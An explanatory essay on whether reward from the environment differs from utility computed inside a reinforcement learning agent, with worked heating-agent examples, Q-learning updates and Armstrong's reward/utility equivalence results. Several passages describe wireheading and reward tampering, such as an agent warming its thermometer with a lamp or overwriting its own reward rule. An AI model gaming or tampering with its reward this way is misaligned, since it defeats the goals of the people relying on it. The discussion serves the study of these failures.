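# Whether reward from the environment differs from utility computed inside the agent in reinforcement learning

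## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the largest total of a number called the reward. In the field's standard diagram, the agent sends actions to its environment, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. But the agent can also compute the reward itself from its sensor readings and memory, using a rule its designer built in. Researchers in reinforcement learning and AI safety have long disagreed about whether this difference matters or is only a different way of drawing the diagram.

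Suppose a heating agent has to keep a room at 20 °C. Once a minute, it reads the temperature to the nearest degree and decides how to set the heater. In version A, a box on the wall sends the agent +1 whenever the room is at 20 °C, and 0 otherwise. In version B, there is no box, and the agent computes the same number itself from a thermometer reading. If both versions take the same actions on the same evening, they get the same sequence of ones and zeros. What, if anything, differs between them?

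### The loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the basic cycle in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; one step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state. Then the cycle repeats. The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

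Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 times the same reward now. A reward of +1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and keeping such totals finite is one reason to discount. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. If a heater warms a room by one degree a minute, a heating agent with γ = 0 has no reason to switch it on at 17 °C, because nothing the agent does can bring the room to 20 °C within the next minute.

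A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Suppose the policy is "heat below 20 °C, then hold". Starting from 17 °C, with γ = 0.9, the evening goes like this:

| Minute | Temperature | Action | Reward just received | Return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 °C | heat | none yet | 8.1 |
| 1 | 18 °C | heat | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 °C | heat | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 °C | hold | 1 | 10 |
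| 4 | 20 °C | hold | 1 | 10 |

Sutton and Barto's textbook treatment assumes that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A thermometer reading seldom contains that much, because whether the room is about to overshoot depends on how hot the radiator already is, and the agent can only infer that from its actions over the last few minutes. More general treatments therefore let the policy depend on the history, the sequence of actions and observations up to the present. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) write the history as Hₜ = (A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ), and their policy assigns a probability to each action given Hₜ.

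That list omits rewards, whereas *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) includes an action, an observation and a reward in each step of the history. Of the two heating agents, Version A needs the reward entry, at least until it has figured out what the box rewards. Version B does not need it, because the recorded temperatures already determine every reward.

### Reward signal, reward function, utility function, value function

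Much of the dispute comes from running these four together.

The reward signal is the number the learner receives at each step and learns from, shown as the zeros and ones in the table. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers ("one at 20 °C, otherwise zero"). It runs in the box in version A and in the agent in version B. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "implemented reward function" for the concrete object, typically a computer program, that turns information about the state into the number the agent maximises. The term is useful because the rule always exists physically somewhere, and someone or something might alter it.

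According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts do not distinguish the reward signal from the reward function, while others reserve "true reward function" for the designers' actual goals and treat the signal as limited, possibly distorted information about them. Two people can therefore agree that an agent "maximises its reward function" and still disagree about what it will do when the thermometer sticks at 20, because one counts the stuck reading as success and the other counts it as a fault that hides a cold room.

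Where the reward function runs also doesn't determine what the agent knows about it. In the usual statement of the problem, found for instance in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts with a list of possible states and actions but not the reward function, and has to learn from the rewards it gets. But Sutton and Barto remark that an agent often knows a good deal about how its rewards depend on its actions. The agent in version A could have the manual for the box, while the agent in version B could have the rule in its own code but use it only to get the current minute's number.

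Lu and colleagues adopt something close to version B as their general definition. Their reward is a function of the history, the latest action and the observation that follows. They note that this departs from Sutton and Barto, who have the environment supply a designated reward signal. For example, a program that plays arcade games from screen images could use the change in the displayed score from one image to the next as its reward, but it would have to read the score off the images. Lu and colleagues add that the observation may include a ready-made reward, which the function then simply returns, so version A becomes a special case of version B.

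A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories so that an agent, or somebody judging it, can compare possible futures. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines it as a function that assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. For the heating agent, it might score a night by its coldest minute or by the longest unbroken spell at 20 °C. Either score applies to the night as a whole. In the forum post *Utility versus Reward function*, which defines utility over states of the world, an agent gets a reward after each action but never "receives" utility; it can only make high-scoring states more or less likely. The easiest way to connect reward and utility is to add up the rewards and call the total utility, as another post, *reinforcement preference and utility*, does. Turning an arbitrary score for whole nights into a number for each minute is harder.

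The definitions of reward and utility do not require reward to be outside the agent and utility to be inside it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. The function defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and an agent can do well by it without containing any representation of it. For example, a bimetallic thermostat can keep a room warm, as its owner wants, without representing that wish.

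The value function is a prediction of the return an agent can expect from each state onward under a given policy. The right-hand column of the table lists these values for the heating agent. The room at 17 °C gives no reward, but its value is 8.1 because three minutes of heating lead to a long run of rewards of 1. Value can also be lower than the immediate reward. In a grid example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, every action in one square earns a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, because those actions take the agent to a spot near the edge, where it tends to collect penalties.

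Learners that use a value function estimate it themselves in both version A and version B. Observing that an animal or a program "works out for itself how good things are" is therefore no evidence about where its reward comes from, because it may only have learned to predict that reward.

The designer's objective is what the builder of the agent wants to happen, and it is different from all four of these. The owner of the room presumably wants to be comfortable without a high fuel bill. A rule that gives a reward of +1 at 20 °C ignores the bill and gives the same reward when nobody is at home.

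### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with its production or delivery, instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The name goes back to experiments Olds and Milner published in 1954. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) recounts that rats in these experiments, with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, stimulated themselves compulsively and passed up rewards such as food.

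If the heating agent also controls a desk lamp next to the thermometer, it can warm the thermometer to 20 °C and leave the room cold. This works in both versions if the box in version A relies on the same thermometer. The agent could also tamper with the box in version A, or with its own code in version B. The lamp changes the information that the reward function reads, which *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes from changing the function itself.

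Metoyer distinguishes wireheading from "farming", in which the agent repeats a rewarded loop in the world while the reward machinery works as built. The example is an agent that keeps dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up earns reward. If the box gave reward for each arrival at 20 °C, and not for each minute spent there, the heating agent could farm it by letting the room cool and warming it again. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. They distinguish it from ordinary reward hacking mainly because the remedies differ. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control the signal and cannot come to control it. The location of the reward function therefore seems important, at least at first sight, because version B puts the function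 inside the system that might interfere with it.

### Three questions and two answers

"Does it matter where the reward comes from?" combines three questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

1. Does the source of the number change how learning proceeds? An agent in version A that spends its first hour in a room between 5 and 19 °C gets nothing but zeros, and has no way to tell from them that 19 is nearly right. In version B the figure 20 is already in the program. Whether that helps depends on what the learning procedure does with the rule besides fetching the current reward.

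2. Does it change which policies are best? "Best" means highest in expected return, or in expected utility, given how the environment behaves. One can hold the rule fixed and move only the place where it runs, or one can change the form of the rule as well, from a number per minute to a score for the whole night. People who say "utility instead of reward" often have both changes in mind, and the answer need not be the same for the two.

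3. Does it change what an agent does once it can affect the source? This is the matter of the lamp. An agent that can foresee the effect of the lamp might judge the plan by the readings it would get, or by whether the room would be warm, and it is not obvious that moving the computation indoors decides which.

One broad answer is that an agent rewarded by its environment and an agent that computes its own utility are the same agent, with the line between agent and environment drawn in a different place. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so they treat the reward computation as external even when it happens inside the agent's body. This view gets some support from how easily the mathematics carries over from one description to the other. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected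 sum of a "received scalar signal". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that "received" is ambiguous. The signal might be something the agent observes or can compute from its observations, or it might be an additional number from an outside observer. They prove their main theorem for the first reading and then extend it to the second.

The other broad answer is that reward and utility give the agent different goals. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner has an incentive to manipulate its reward sensor. They propose an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn, instead of maximising the signal itself. Daniel Dewey similarly argues for agents that score whole histories instead of summing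 rewards. On this view, a reward maximiser in the heating example tries to receive ones, while an agent that judges its plans by a suitable utility function tries to make the room warm, so the two act differently once a lamp is within reach.

A related complaint comes from people thinking about animals. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, which credits Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with putting the argument well, notes that a brain has no direct access to the world and must infer its state from electrical impulses. The brain receives no reward directly either, so it must infer that too, from changes in the state of the world. The post concludes that the reward mechanism belongs in the model of the agent. On its own, this is a claim about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, and someone who thinks that boundary is a convention could accept it without changing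 their view.

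## Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, version B of the heating agent does not reward itself, although it seems to because a few lines of its own program produce the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses "agent" to mean only the part that learns and makes decisions, not everything inside a robot's casing or an animal's skin. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore environment, and so are a person's muscles and eyes, since deciding to lift an arm does not guarantee that the arm goes up.

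The reward computation also belongs to the environment because it defines the task. A learner that could set its own reward would have no task left, because it could pick the largest number available. Placing the computation outside the learner's control is a requirement for a well-posed problem, and no experiment could confirm or refute it. In version B, the comparison with 20 °C may run on the same chip as the learning procedure, but the learner can only choose between "heat" and "hold", and neither choice alters the comparison.

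The rule gives less guidance if the agent can also choose to overwrite the stored 20 with the current reading. A modeller can treat the stored number as part of the state that actions affect, and the same mathematics still applies. But the task has changed, because the agent can now earn the reward either by keeping the room warm or by overwriting the number.

The boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, not what it knows, so the reward rule in version B stays outside the learner even if the learner knows it perfectly. The boundary has no single correct position. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are turns of the steering wheel, torques at the tyres, twitches of muscle or choices of destination. Similarly, the heating agent's actions could be turning the heater on and off, or setting target temperatures for an ordinary thermostat, which would then be part of the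 environment. One machine can contain several agents, and one agent's decisions can form part of the state another faces. How the designer represents states and actions can still strongly affect how well the agent performs.

### Two diagrams of one learner

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, applies this idea to animals in two diagrams. One is the field's standard picture, which places a critic, the component that computes the reward signal, inside the environment.

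The other diagram splits the environment into an external and an internal part. The internal environment contains the critic and sits with the agent inside a box labelled "Organism". It receives sensations from the external environment and sends states and rewards to the agent. The agent sends back "decisions", which the internal environment turns into actions on the world. A pat on the head is still a reward in the everyday sense, but the internal environment converts it into a signal before it reaches the agent.

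Version B fits the second diagram directly. The casing is the organism, the comparison with 20 °C is the critic, and the learning procedure is the agent. Version A can fit it too, since something inside the casing has to turn the pulse from the wall box into a number.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, redraws both diagrams and notes that all reward signals therefore arise within the organism. The agent in this view is only the component that handles reward-based learning, and its actions can include releasing a hormone or adjusting a setting inside the body. Barto also borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz between rewards, which are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, and reward signals, which are produced by neurons in its brain. Someone who says that reward comes from the world and someone who says that it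 comes from the brain can both be right if the first means the food and the second means the signal.

Some learning systems also have an "adaptive critic", a value function that learns to predict the return. Despite its name, it sits inside the agent in both diagrams.

Barto thinks the two environments don't correspond to the psychologists' distinction between extrinsic motivation (working for a prize) and intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake). Curiosity, an intrinsic motivation, often needs an unfamiliar object in the outside world, while the extrinsic reward from a drink of water depends on thirst. He proposes a continuum instead, from rewards closely tied to survival and reproduction to rewards, such as those of play, that contribute to them slowly and uncertainly.

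### Two updates, worked in both versions

Moving the critic would matter for learning if the learning rule treated a computed reward differently from a delivered one. Q-learning, a standard method, does not. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

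where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. On the first evening, the room starts at 19 °C and the agent heats it to 20 °C. On the second evening, the room starts at 18 °C and the agent heats it to 19 °C.

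| Step | Reward from the box (A) | Reward computed inside (B) | New estimate for heating, in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C to 20 °C | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5 |
| 18 °C to 19 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 |

The second step brings no reward, but heating at 18 °C gains value because it leads to 19 °C, where the agent has already learned to expect reward from heating. The two versions now have the same estimates. If they also make the same random choices when they explore, they will take the same next action, receive the same next reward and stay identical.

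Singh, Barto and Chentanez built a program that illustrates the same point. Their simulated agent lives in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. It gets an external reward for making the monkey cry out, and an internal critic rewards changes in light or sound according to how poorly the agent predicted them. The Q-learning update for the agent's overall behaviour uses the sum of the two rewards. In Barto's words, the framework "does not care" where the reward signal comes from.

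The two versions are equivalent only because Q-learning needs the reward just for steps that have already happened. A learner that could run the version B rule on temperatures it had not yet reached could compute their rewards in advance, which it could not do with a single number from the box.

### When the reward depends on the body

The heating agent observes the temperature on which its reward depends. In animals, many rewards depend on hunger, thirst or body heat as well as on the animal's surroundings. A learner with such a reward needs the relevant internal conditions, or enough information to infer them, among its inputs, because the state is meant to contain everything that bears on the future.

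A clear case comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's drive, D, as the distance between its present internal state and the set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

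reward = D(state before) − D(state after)

Their general formula combines many bodily variables and has two adjustable exponents, but with a single variable it can reduce to ordinary distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 20 and a meal adds 2 units. For an animal at 17, the meal reduces the distance from 3 to 1, so the reward is +2. For an animal at 21, the same meal increases the distance from 1 to 3, so the reward is −2. For an animal at 19, the reward is 0, because the meal moves it from one unit below the set point to one unit above.

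Now suppose that the learner's inputs include the meal but not the energy level, so it has only one estimate for eating, whether it is hungry or full. If it learns with α = 0.5, counts only the immediate reward, and eats alternately at levels 17 and 21, the estimate goes from 0 to 1, then to −0.5, 0.75 and −0.625. After the first meal, the estimate always has the wrong sign for the next one. If the energy level were also an input, the learner would keep a separate estimate for each level, and these would settle at +2 for 17 and −2 for 21.

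This failure does not depend on where the reward is computed. If a vet measured the animal's blood and sent the correct reward from outside, a learner that could not sense its own hunger would show the same swings. Barto therefore writes the state as a pair, with one component internal to the organism and one external. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* follows the same convention and counts the body's dynamics as part of the environment.

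Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer which suggests that hunger affects behaviour directly, not only through the reward. Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, and they ran more slowly as soon as she tested them well fed. If hunger had affected them only by changing the reward, they would have kept up their speed until they had eaten a few less satisfying meals. The result does not fit the simplest form of Q-learning either, even with hunger among its inputs. That method stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, so it would have had no estimate based on running while full. The rats must have applied something they learned while hungry to running while full.

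Homeostatic reward also ties the reward signal to a recognisable goal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if an animal discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of its deviations from the set point lowest. Their proof uses continuous time, but the reason is easy to see in steps. If Dₜ is the distance at step t, the discounted rewards add up as follows:

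(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so the total can rise only if the later distances shrink. Without discounting, changes along the way cancel out. An animal that starves from 17 down to 5 and then eats its way back to 17 receives −12 followed by +12, the same total as one that stayed at 17. With γ = 0.9, the detour lowers its total by 1.2. Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount. Their claim goes further than the proof, which shows that discounting would benefit an animal with this kind of reward but not that discounting evolved for that purpose.

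They also use the theory to explain how animals prepare for a disturbance. In an experiment they describe, animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, agents could respond to the cue with a warming reaction or do nothing. The agents learned the warming reaction because it kept their temperature closer to the set point. This shows that an ordinary learner whose critic takes the body's state as input could produce the pattern, but not that the animals learned it in the same way.

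The playroom agent's internal reward shrinks as its predictions improve, but its value estimates depend only on sensor readings and actions, not on how good those predictions have become. The value of switching on the light therefore keeps changing while the room looks the same. Singh and colleagues use this effect to make the agent repeat a surprising event until it gets "bored" and moves on to something else. Leaving prediction quality out of the learner's inputs helps the agent explore, but its estimates never describe a fixed task.

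### The objection that the agent infers its reward

Some people still think that reward belongs inside the agent. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* contrasts Sutton and Barto's rule with Yoav Goldberg's objection that a brain has to infer its rewards, just as it constructs colour from incoming signals. The post adds that a reward generated wholly by the agent already breaks the assumption that rewards come from the environment.

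In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield make a related argument from psychology and neuroscience, which they call the "reward paradox". A program learning to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score through a dedicated input, while a human player sees the score on the screen along with everything else. Animals in nature receive no score. They get sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and have to infer the value of these themselves.

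Barto had answered the general complaint in 2012, before Goldberg made it. He argued that the reinforcement learning framework is abstract enough that it isn't limited to rewards from outside. It requires a function that turns states into reward signals, but assumes nothing about what computes that function. If a brain infers an apple's value from its taste and the brain's own hunger, the part that makes the inference is the critic, and the number it passes on is the reward signal. The inference can be wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce the drive, and they suggest that mistaken estimates could lead to overeating.

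This reply successfully defends the mathematics. A wholly internal reward breaks the framework only if "agent" means the whole organism, and Barto rejects that reading. But he acknowledges that the theory takes the reward signal as given and does not describe the processes that generate it, so it leaves out much of what psychologists want to know about motivation. Barto considers this an advantage because it lets the same theory apply to many kinds of system. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists a wider habit in the field, modelling environments instead of agents, among the dogmas that have shaped modern reinforcement learning.

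Juechems and Summerfield accept that treating bodily states as part of the environment can account for hunger, but they find this approach harder to extend to moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger may be worth less to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian, but it sounds odd to call a moral conviction part of the environment.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary according to what the agent can control, so even a person's own convictions can count as part of the environment, odd as that sounds. A vegetarian at a barbecue usually cannot decide to find the hamburger appealing, so the component that is learning what to eat cannot change the conviction any more than it can change the menu. Goals that people choose are harder to classify this way. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new set points, for money or professional status as well as for food, and that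 a student might first settle on becoming a lawyer and then work to close the distance to that goal. If the student picks the set point, part of the reward function is under the student's control. Sutton and Barto's scheme still allows a modeller to describe this with two agents, one that sets goals and one that pursues them, but it does not specify what rewards the agent that sets the goals.

### The 2011 dispute over names

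A similar disagreement arose over artificial agents in April 2011, when Tim Tyler (2011) recommended Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* in a newsgroup thread of the same name. The paper proposes history-scoring agents, which Dewey calls observation-utility maximisers. Curt Welch replied the same day that these agents were simply reward maximisers and that Dewey had apparently failed to notice.

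Welch argued that any real machine that maximises expected utility must contain a part that calculates the utility. An observer can therefore view it as two machines, one that calculates utility and one that picks actions to maximise it. Viewed this way, it is a reinforcement learner with its critic inside the machine. The part that calculates utility is a physical object that the agent could tamper with. Welch therefore concluded that Dewey's utility maximisers would also wirehead once they became intelligent enough, as Dewey had argued reward maximisers would.

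Tyler thought that there was "some difference". A designer who puts the critic inside the agent can build in the goal directly, along with the machinery for pursuing it. If the critic is outside, the agent has to work out the goal from the rewards it receives. He illustrated this with an agent whose record contains four steps:

| Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | 1 |
| B | E | 3 |
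| A | E | 3 |
| B | D | 1 |

The agent observes A again. A reward maximiser would most likely choose E, which has earned a reward of 3 each time, compared with 1 for D. A utility function could still rate D higher, because the designer can define it however they like.

Welch pointed out that the designer also chooses the rewards, and that a designer who wanted D would not have rewarded E so highly. This is a fair answer to the example, which gives the two agents different preferences as well as different designs. He guessed that, with enough training, a reward learner could act like a maximiser of any given utility function. Tyler thought that was probably right, at least for finite sequences of observations and actions, provided that the designer could also program the agent's brain and reward function and give it false memories from before it was switched on. These conditions are generous,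 because without the false memories or a long period of training, the utility maximiser starts with information about its goal that the reward learner still has to acquire.

Tyler also thought that the word "observation" in Dewey's name for these agents put the emphasis in the wrong place, because utility should be a function of the agent's expected sensory inputs and its internal state. The homeostatic critic takes much the same inputs, but researchers call its output a reward. If "utility" and "reward" can describe the same calculation, readers can't tell from the word alone how an agent uses the result.

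Tyler conceded that moving the critic might make little difference to wireheading, and he expected agents like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care. In his division into two machines, Welch assumed that the machine that picks actions tries to maximise whatever the calculating machine will produce. But it could instead use the calculating machine as it now stands to score possible futures, including those in which someone has altered that machine. Welch's diagram doesn't distinguish between these two arrangements.

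## When a utility function can be rewritten as a reward signal

An agent whose utility function scores states of the world still has to choose its actions based on what it has observed. Suppose the heating agent's utility function gives 1 if the room ends the night warm and 0 if it ends cold. After a long run of readings of 20 °C, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the room being warm and 0.1 to the thermometer being stuck in a cold room. Its policy depends only on the history, which is the same in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. The two possibilities therefore affect its decisions only through the expected utility given the history, which is 0.9. The same reading can lead to a lower expected utility if the history shows that the agent has just pointed a lamp at the thermometer.

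Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function* starts from this point and asks when a designer can replace a utility function with rewards for single steps. Armstrong counts the two as equivalent if maximising either one leads to the same policies, and he lets each reward depend on the whole history so far. His four theorems cover both directions of translation, for agents that act a known number of times and for agents that may act forever:

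| | From rewards to a utility function | From a utility function to rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Known number of steps | always possible | always possible |
| Endless future, discounted rewards | possible if the rewards are bounded | possible if later actions eventually stop mattering, but the rewards may grow without limit |

### A known number of steps

To turn rewards into a utility function, Armstrong simply adds them up. Going the other way, he picks any policy π′ as a default and writes V(U, π′, h) for the expected utility, given the history h, if the agent follows π′ from then on. The reward for a step is the change in this expectation:

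R(h) = V(U, π′, h) − V(U, π′, h⁻)

where h⁻ is the history one step earlier.

For example, suppose an agent acts twice, choosing a or b each time, and the utility is 1 for the sequence a, b and 0 for the other three. The default policy picks each action with probability 1/2. Before the agent acts, the expected utility is 1/4. Choosing a raises it to 1/2, and choosing b lowers it to 0. The rewards follow from these changes:

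| Actions | First reward | Second reward | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| a, b | +1/4 | +1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| b, a | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| b, b | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

Every total is the utility minus 1/4. The intermediate expectations cancel, because each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the utility at the end minus the expectation at the start, and the agent cannot change the latter. (Armstrong's own version does not subtract the starting expectation from the first reward. The first rewards are then 1/2 and 0, and the totals equal the utility exactly.)

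The choice of default policy changes when the rewards arrive but not which policy is best. If the default is "always a", the expected utility stays at 0 until the agent completes the sequence a, b, so the only reward is +1 at the end. If the default is "a, then b", the expected utility starts at 1 and the agent gets a reward of −1 at its first mistake. Potential-based shaping, a technique for speeding up learning, moves reward between steps in a similar way.

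The translation requires a lot of knowledge, because someone has to work out what the first a makes possible before assigning it a reward of +1/4. Armstrong's proofs need exact probabilities, so they establish the equivalence only for an agent with unlimited reasoning power. He thinks that in practice utility functions are most useful when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and reward functions when the designer knows which local moves are best.

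The utility function also has to cover past states, not just the final one. A commenter on the post imagined a world better than the present one that the agent can reach only by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. A reward function can penalise the killing when it happens. A utility function can penalise it if it scores the whole history of states, but not if it scores only the final state.

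### Endless futures

For an agent that may act forever, Armstrong defines the utility of a history as the discounted sum of its rewards, which is finite if the rewards are bounded. To go from utility to rewards, he again uses the change in expected utility, but divides it by a power of the discount rate. For a history h of m steps, with m greater than 1:

R(h) = γ⁻ᵐ [V(U, π′, h) − V(U, π′, h⁻)]

The factor γ⁻ᵐ offsets the discount later applied to the reward. Armstrong proves that the construction works if the utility function "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that after m steps, the expected utilities of any two ways of continuing differ by less than some f(m) that shrinks to zero as m grows.

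Even then, the rewards can grow without limit. Suppose choosing a at step i adds βⁱ to the utility, where β is between 0 and 1, and choosing b adds nothing. With "always b" as the default, the reward for choosing a at step i is (β/γ)ⁱ, which grows without limit if β is larger than γ. (The post has this inequality backwards, as its own formula shows.) With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the reward at step 100 is about 223, although the utility of the whole infinite history is at most 19. This utility function puts more weight on the distant future than the discount rate does, so the rewards have to grow to compensate. Here the designer could choose a larger γ. But if choosing a at step i adds 1/i² instead, the rewards eventually grow without limit for every γ below 1.

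Armstrong's counterexample is a utility function that gives 1 if the agent chooses *a* forever and 0 if it ever chooses *b*. He takes always choosing *b* as the default. The expected utility under this default is zero after every history, so every reward is zero and the reward maximiser has no reason to choose *a*.

The construction fails for that default, and for any other that is certain to choose b eventually, but a suitable reward does exist. A reward of −1 for the first b, and 0 at every other step, gives "always a" a return of 0 and every policy that might choose b a negative return, so the best policy is the same as under the utility function. Armstrong's formula also works here if the default is "always a". It then gives a penalty of γ⁻ᵐ for a first b at step m, which has the same weight after discounting whatever the value of m. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at step 100 would be about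 38,000.

The simple reward of −1 for a freeze agrees with the utility function about the best policy but not about the others. Suppose an owner cares only that the pipes never freeze. If the agent keeps the old boiler running, the pipes will certainly freeze in hour 100. If it replaces the boiler now, there is an even chance that the pipes freeze in the first hour, and otherwise they never freeze. The expected utility is 0 for keeping the boiler and 0.5 for replacing it. But with γ = 0.9, the expected return is about −0.00003 for keeping the boiler and −0.5 for replacing it, so an agent that maximises reward keeps the old boiler.

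This is a general limit on discounted rewards. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider a utility that is the discounted sum of a number between 0 and 1 for each step. If two histories agree before step t, their utilities can differ by at most γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 at the start, below 1 after 22 shared steps, and below 0.0003 after 100. Mathematicians call such a function continuous because histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Armstrong's counterexample violates the bound, because the difference in utility between continuing with a and switching to b is still 1 after a million steps. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant raises the bound, but it still shrinks to zero as the number of shared steps grows.

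For some utility functions that break the bound, no bounded discounted reward has even the same best policies. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 − 1/k if its owner opens it in year k, and nothing if the owner never opens it. There is no best policy, because waiting one more year is always better than opening it now, but waiting forever is worth nothing. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that maximises reward in any computable environment, to continuous utility functions in general, and prove that such a function always has a best policy. Every bounded discounted reward gives a continuous utility, so none can replace the wine owner's utility function. Armstrong's statement that some bounded utility functions have no corresponding reward function is therefore right for bounded rewards,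 even though his own example does not prove it.

Rewriting a utility function as rewards also requires care if the agent's history can end early. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns a reward of 2, but action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. The constant −1/4 in the two-step example was harmless because every history received it exactly once, but here a longer life means more subtractions. A sum of rewards treats death as zero reward from then on, whereas a utility function over histories can assign any value to a history that ends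 early.

### Rewards without memory

Most learning algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action and next state. In the two-step example, choosing b at the second step earns +1/2 if the first action was a and 0 if it was b, so the rewards are Markov only if the state records the first action.

A Markov reward is enough if the designer wants one particular policy that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that the designer can give +1 when the agent's action matches the policy and −1 otherwise. But this requires the designer to have already solved the problem. It also ties the reward to one way of behaving, which is hard to combine with other goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows two routes to a big cheese,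 one past a small blue cheese and the other past a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three cheeses, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether Markov rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A designer has one of these tasks in mind and chooses a reward function for a learner. The reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower return. For each kind of task, they prove that some environment contains a task that no Markov reward can express.

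One of their examples works like the logical operation "exclusive or". Suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn and either heats or skips each one. The fuse can carry only one heater, so the owner wants exactly one room heated and doesn't mind which. The state includes which room the agent is in, but not what it did in the other.

Suppose a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Heating room 1 and skipping room 2 is then at least as good as heating both, so skipping room 2 must give at least as much reward as heating it. Skipping room 1 and heating room 2 is at least as good as skipping both, so heating room 2 must give at least as much reward as skipping it. The two actions therefore give the same reward in room 2, and the same reasoning applies to room 1. All four policies have the same return, including the two the owner wanted to rule out. Letting the acceptable policies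 have slightly different returns does not help, because skipping room 2 would then have to give both more and less reward than heating it.

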